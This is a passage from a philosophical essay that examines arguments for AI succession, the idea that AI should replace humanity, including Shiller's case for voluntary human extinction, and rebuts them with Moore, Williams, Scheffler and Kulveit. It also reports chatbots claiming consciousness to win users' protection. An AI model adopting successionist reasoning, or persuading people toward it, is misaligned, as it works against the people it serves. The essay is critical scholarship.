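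A successionist could try to avoid the extra premise by defining "better" as "more evolved". G. E. Moore attacked such definitions in 1903. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he held that goodness is simple and that nobody can analyse it in non-moral terms, and he called the attempt "the naturalistic fallacy". One of his targets was Herbert Spencer, who often wrote as if "more evolved" meant "higher". It is sensible to ask whether a more evolved way of life is a better one. If "better" meant "more evolved", the question would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried.

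Many philosophers now think Moore proved less than he hoped. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and people could once sensibly doubt that water was H₂O, but it is. Perhaps goodness will also turn out to be some natural property. But chemists had evidence about water, and a successionist who thinks that goodness is whatever evolution favours would need evidence too. The successionist would also have to explain away Huxley's examples of the murderer and the lichens.

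### The parity argument

A careful successionist can grant all of this and still cite the past as a natural precedent, but only to answer critics, who often call AI succession a uniquely terrible wrong. The successionist can reply that several kinds of human once shared the earth, only ours is left, and few of us feel guilty about it. On this argument, if it was acceptable for us to replace the other hominins, and AI succession would be similar, then we should accept AI succession too, or at least stop calling it uniquely wrong.

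But we could also be consistent by condemning both. The philosopher Bernard Williams remarks in *The Human Prejudice* that other hominids have disappeared, "probably with our assistance". If that assistance included killing them, the precedent is a crime, and it does not make a second crime any better. Mill refused to excuse bad acts for being natural, because nearly all bad acts are natural.

Being pleased with the result doesn't make the process acceptable either. In Mill's day people believed that the Great Fire of London had made the city healthier. Mill pointed out that the fire would have had the same effect if arsonists had started it, and they would still have been criminals. Similarly, a woman whose parents met as refugees can be glad to be alive without approving of the war they fled.

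The earlier hominins who were our direct ancestors would surely not have been right to prevent us from evolving. They could have done so only by stopping their own children and grandchildren from having families, and those descendants threatened nobody.

The Neanderthals were in a different position. Their line had separated from ours more than half a million years ago, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their lands. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, violence, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers each contributed. If a band of Neanderthals had known how it would end, it is hard to see why it would have been wrong for them to keep the newcomers out, provided they could do so without cruelty. They had no duty to give up their children's future for the achievements of strangers, even if, as a successionist might object,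 the world would then have lacked Mozart and modern medicine. Their own descendants might also have achieved a great deal.

People today are in an easier position than those Neanderthals, who could have protected themselves only by turning away living people who needed somewhere to hunt. Nobody is turned away if we decide not to build a successor. That would change if AI systems that could suffer already existed, because we would then owe them decent treatment, though we would not have to give them the earth.

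Interbreeding weakens the comparison further. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some Neanderthals have living descendants, whereas AI systems cannot have children with us. However, 2% is only about what a person inherits on average from one great-great-great-great-grandparent, and conquerors have often had children with the people they conquered, so interbreeding doesn't show that the replacement was kind. A successionist can add that a model trained on human writing may inherit more from us than we did from the Neanderthals. That may be true of knowledge, but a Neanderthal mother could watch her half-Neanderthal child grow up, and training a model on people's writing doesn't give them a child to raise.

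The parity argument therefore answers the objection that AI succession would be unprecedented, but critics can still object that it would be wrong for the same reasons as earlier exterminations.

### Whether small steps make a large change acceptable

Successionists can also appeal to how gradually our direct ancestors changed. No *Homo erectus* mother gave birth to a modern human, and no one had reason to protest at any point in the long change from one to the other. If AI systems take over human roles one at a time, and people are content with each change, it may seem unreasonable to object to the overall result.

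A series of steps can each seem acceptable and still lead to an unacceptable result, as a puzzle the philosopher Warren Quinn described in 1990 shows. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has a thousand settings, and each week he may turn it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every step seems worth taking. Eventually he is rich and in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start. Although he judged each step correctly, he made the mistake of comparing each setting only with the one before it.

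Gradual change spares people sudden losses and gives them time to notice what is happening and reverse it. The second advantage disappears if the change is irreversible, as it could be if people handed over skills and institutions that they could not later recover. We also can't judge whether the final state is good from how slowly it came about. Evolution has slowly turned some free-living animals into parasites with hardly any nervous system, and if our descendants went the same way, we would not consider the outcome any better because it took a million years.

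### Replacement without evolution

The best independent case for succession makes no use of evolution. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires.
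3. We should make future generations much better off whenever it would cost us fairly little, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live better lives than humans do.
5. Once such beings are possible, we should therefore arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

If an artificial life contained twice as much well-being as a human one and needed a tenth of the resources, the same resources would support 20 times as much well-being.

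Shiller proposes that humanity dwindle, with each generation much smaller than the last. He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't think anyone should lose the right to have children. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or some 900 years, to die out, and nobody would die early. He calls gradual extinction "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

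Shiller's moral case depends mostly on the third premise, which he supports with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate. Yet large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who suffered would never have existed under a different policy. Since we have not made those particular people worse off, the wrong must lie in bringing about a world where people do worse than others would have done in their place. Shiller sees no good way to separate this from a reason to bring about a world where people do better than others would have done.

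Opponents can appeal to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view we should look after whoever will live, but we have no reason to swap one population for a happier one. Shiller can fairly reply that nearly every policy with effects in the far future swaps one population for another, so Narveson's rule gives little guidance on such policies.

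But Shiller's premises also support conclusions that most people won't want to accept. He says that a stronger thesis, that we should replace all animal life on earth, is about as plausible. His artificial beings would also have to be replaced as soon as somebody designed ones that were happier or needed fewer resources, and so would their successors. People who reject these conclusions have a reason to doubt the third premise, even if they can't say exactly what is wrong with it. Shiller accepts that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

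He considers whether people could improve themselves instead. He thinks repairing bodies and minds that evolution did not design for repair would probably be harder than starting again, and that improved humans would still need farmland. Some people value human beings for the diversity they add. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

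The second premise now looks optimistic, because developers struggle even to check what values their models have. Shiller could answer that this is only a reason for delay, since his argument concerns what we should do once we can make such beings reliably.

### The charge of speciesism

Shiller suspects that people who reject his conclusion are biased by attachment to their own kind, which he says also leads people to favour their own sex or race. Philosophers call an unjustified preference for one's own species speciesism, a term Peter Singer popularised.

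Williams replies that the preference for humans differs from racism in structure. When racists have to justify themselves, they make false claims about other people's intelligence or character. But if we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone. He accepts that this difference doesn't prove the preference innocent.

Williams's main argument is that people who favour humans don't have to claim that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, because nothing matters to the universe. They only have to claim that humans matter more to us. Singer would base our treatment of a creature on properties such as self-awareness and rationality, but Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because we value them, then being human can count for the same reason, and Singer's standard has no better foundation than a preference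 for humans.

Williams then imagines wise, fair and well-informed aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never be better until someone removes us. People who have given up every special loyalty to humanity might have to agree with them. He ends by asking, "Which side are you on?"

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) reports two replies from Williams's critics. Singer says that if there really were no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should resist our tribal instincts and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Julian Savulescu thinks a person could resist the aliens out of self-interest, but he also thinks we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that an appeal to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right.

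Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon, he thinks, we would hardly care, so being biologically human can't be what matters. Grau replies that "human being" in the moral sense is an everyday idea, much older than genetics, and that we would go on counting our silicon neighbours as human. This reply defends Williams against the charge that he gives moral weight to chromosomes, but successionists can use it too. If silicon neighbours could be human in the sense that matters, some future AI systems might be too, after living among us for long enough. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to welcome those systems into it, though not to remove everyone else.

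Williams's view has other limits. He admits that group loyalty often goes with lies and violence, and Grau doesn't try to say how much species membership should count. Williams also thinks our relations with animals are special because animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, but AI systems might be able to. He says that anyone who met intelligent aliens and asked only how we should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem. He suggests that if the two sides were too different to live together, they might have to live apart and agree not to attack each other. His argument therefore defends people who refuse to step aside, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the other side says.

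### Whether machines could continue what people value

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason for wanting humanity to continue. He asks us to imagine learning that we will live out our normal lives but the earth will be destroyed thirty days after our death. He thinks many of us would lose interest in much of what we do. A scientist would see little point in a cancer treatment that needed decades of work, and even music and scholarship might seem less worthwhile. He expects much the same effect in a second version, where nobody dies early but no more children are born. Scheffler calls the survival of other people after we die the "collective afterlife", and argues that our activities depend on it more than we realise. He also argues that valuing a practice partly means wanting it to last.

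The second version closely resembles Shiller's plan, except that Shiller's last humans would have artificial company, which he expects to save them from despair. John Danaher offers some support for this in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that human-like artificial beings could provide a collective afterlife and so make our lives more meaningful.

Whether machines could carry on human practices depends on the practice. They might go on proving theorems, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer and no babies to sing lullabies to. A practice also survives only if somebody still cares about it. A machine that performed Bach to an empty planet without enjoying it would be more like a music box than a musician. Danaher's argument is a reason to create artificial offspring but not to replace humans with them, just as parents can have a second child without giving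 up the first. However, Scheffler's claims about how people would react are guesses, and some people might take comfort in artificial heirs.

### Consent, irreversibility and doubt about consciousness

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds several objections in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He also denies that people alive today have any right to choose extinction for everyone who might come after them.

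Shiller's plan is voluntary, which avoids the charge of force, but humanity would not die out if even a small minority refused and nobody coerced them. If 1% of people refused, about 80 million would go on having children. Even a community of 10,000 that doubled each generation would number about ten billion after 20 generations. The plan therefore needs either nearly universal agreement or the force that Shiller rejects. He could settle for a world in which most people had stopped having children and a minority had not, but humans would then coexist with AI rather than be replaced by it.

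The appeal to future people is weaker. We can't ask the unborn for consent to anything, including being born, and on many views a person who never exists has no complaint. The objection from consent therefore works best on behalf of living people, who can refuse.

Extinction is also irreversible, and Kulveit points out that we understand consciousness and value too poorly to know what we would be destroying. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the successors feel nothing, L the loss if we replace ourselves and they don't, and d the cost of waiting if they turn out to be conscious after all. If waiting would settle the question, it is the better choice whenever

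qL > (1 − q)d

With q at 10%, we should wait unless the loss from delay would be more than a ninth of what we stand to lose by not waiting. A successionist might reply that the machine future could be so vast and happy that even a short delay would lose more than that. But conscious AI systems could begin to live good lives alongside us, so the only loss from waiting is the extra well-being they could have had with our share of the resources.

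A better reply is that waiting may never settle the question. Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious. But he also argues that if an artificial creature behaved as we do because of similar processes, we should credit it with similar experiences, as we do with other animals. He rightly adds that people who rely only on doubts about consciousness will have no answer left if those doubts go away. While the doubts remain, though, replacement would risk the lives and hopes of people who never agreed to it. Kulveit also warns that we shouldn't let AI systems talk us out of our doubts. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o became emotionally dependent on it and campaigned for its rights, which shows that a system can be persuasive without having made any progress in moral philosophy.

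### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit spends most of his essay explaining why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He starts from the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. Many AI researchers know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they work to make it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear being on the wrong side of history, and believe from long experience that technology makes life better.

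An idea that relieves these tensions is more likely to spread. Successionism relieves most of them at once, because researchers who accept it can believe that they are heroes, that history is moving in their direction and that the future will be good. Such an ideology can arise without anyone designing it. People recombine familiar ideas, such as human wickedness, machines as our children, the widening circle of moral concern and the inevitability of progress, and the combinations that relieve the most tension spread furthest. AI systems may now help spread these ideas. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious and talk of partnership with humans can win attention and protection from users, although developers often train their models to deny being conscious.

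Several readers objected that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. One pointed out that the same method could be used against Kulveit's own side, since the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy fearing AI because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. This reader added that if we explained every belief by the comfort it brings, we would have to distrust nearly all of them. Another complained that writers who use the language of memetics to explain their opponents' views seldom make testable predictions.

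Kulveit answered that many ideas spread because they are useful, like the rule that drivers stop at a red light, and that he doesn't think most spread by relieving tension. But successionism, he said, doesn't help anyone predict events or coordinate with other people, so something else must explain its spread. He doubted that good arguments do. In ethics and in forecasts of the far future, he said, a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so people without philosophical discipline tend to adopt whatever suits the beliefs they already hold. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses. He agreed that the spread of worries about AI risk is an interesting case too, and that he should have used more than one example.

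This answer is a good reason not to treat the popularity of successionism among AI researchers as evidence for it. It doesn't affect Shiller's argument, whose premises anyone can examine, and Shiller was not defending a job at an AI company. Kulveit supports his account with quotations from successionists and offers no survey data. But he says the tension should be greatest among people closest to the development of advanced AI. Researchers could test this by asking people what they think of succession before they join an AI company and again a few years later.
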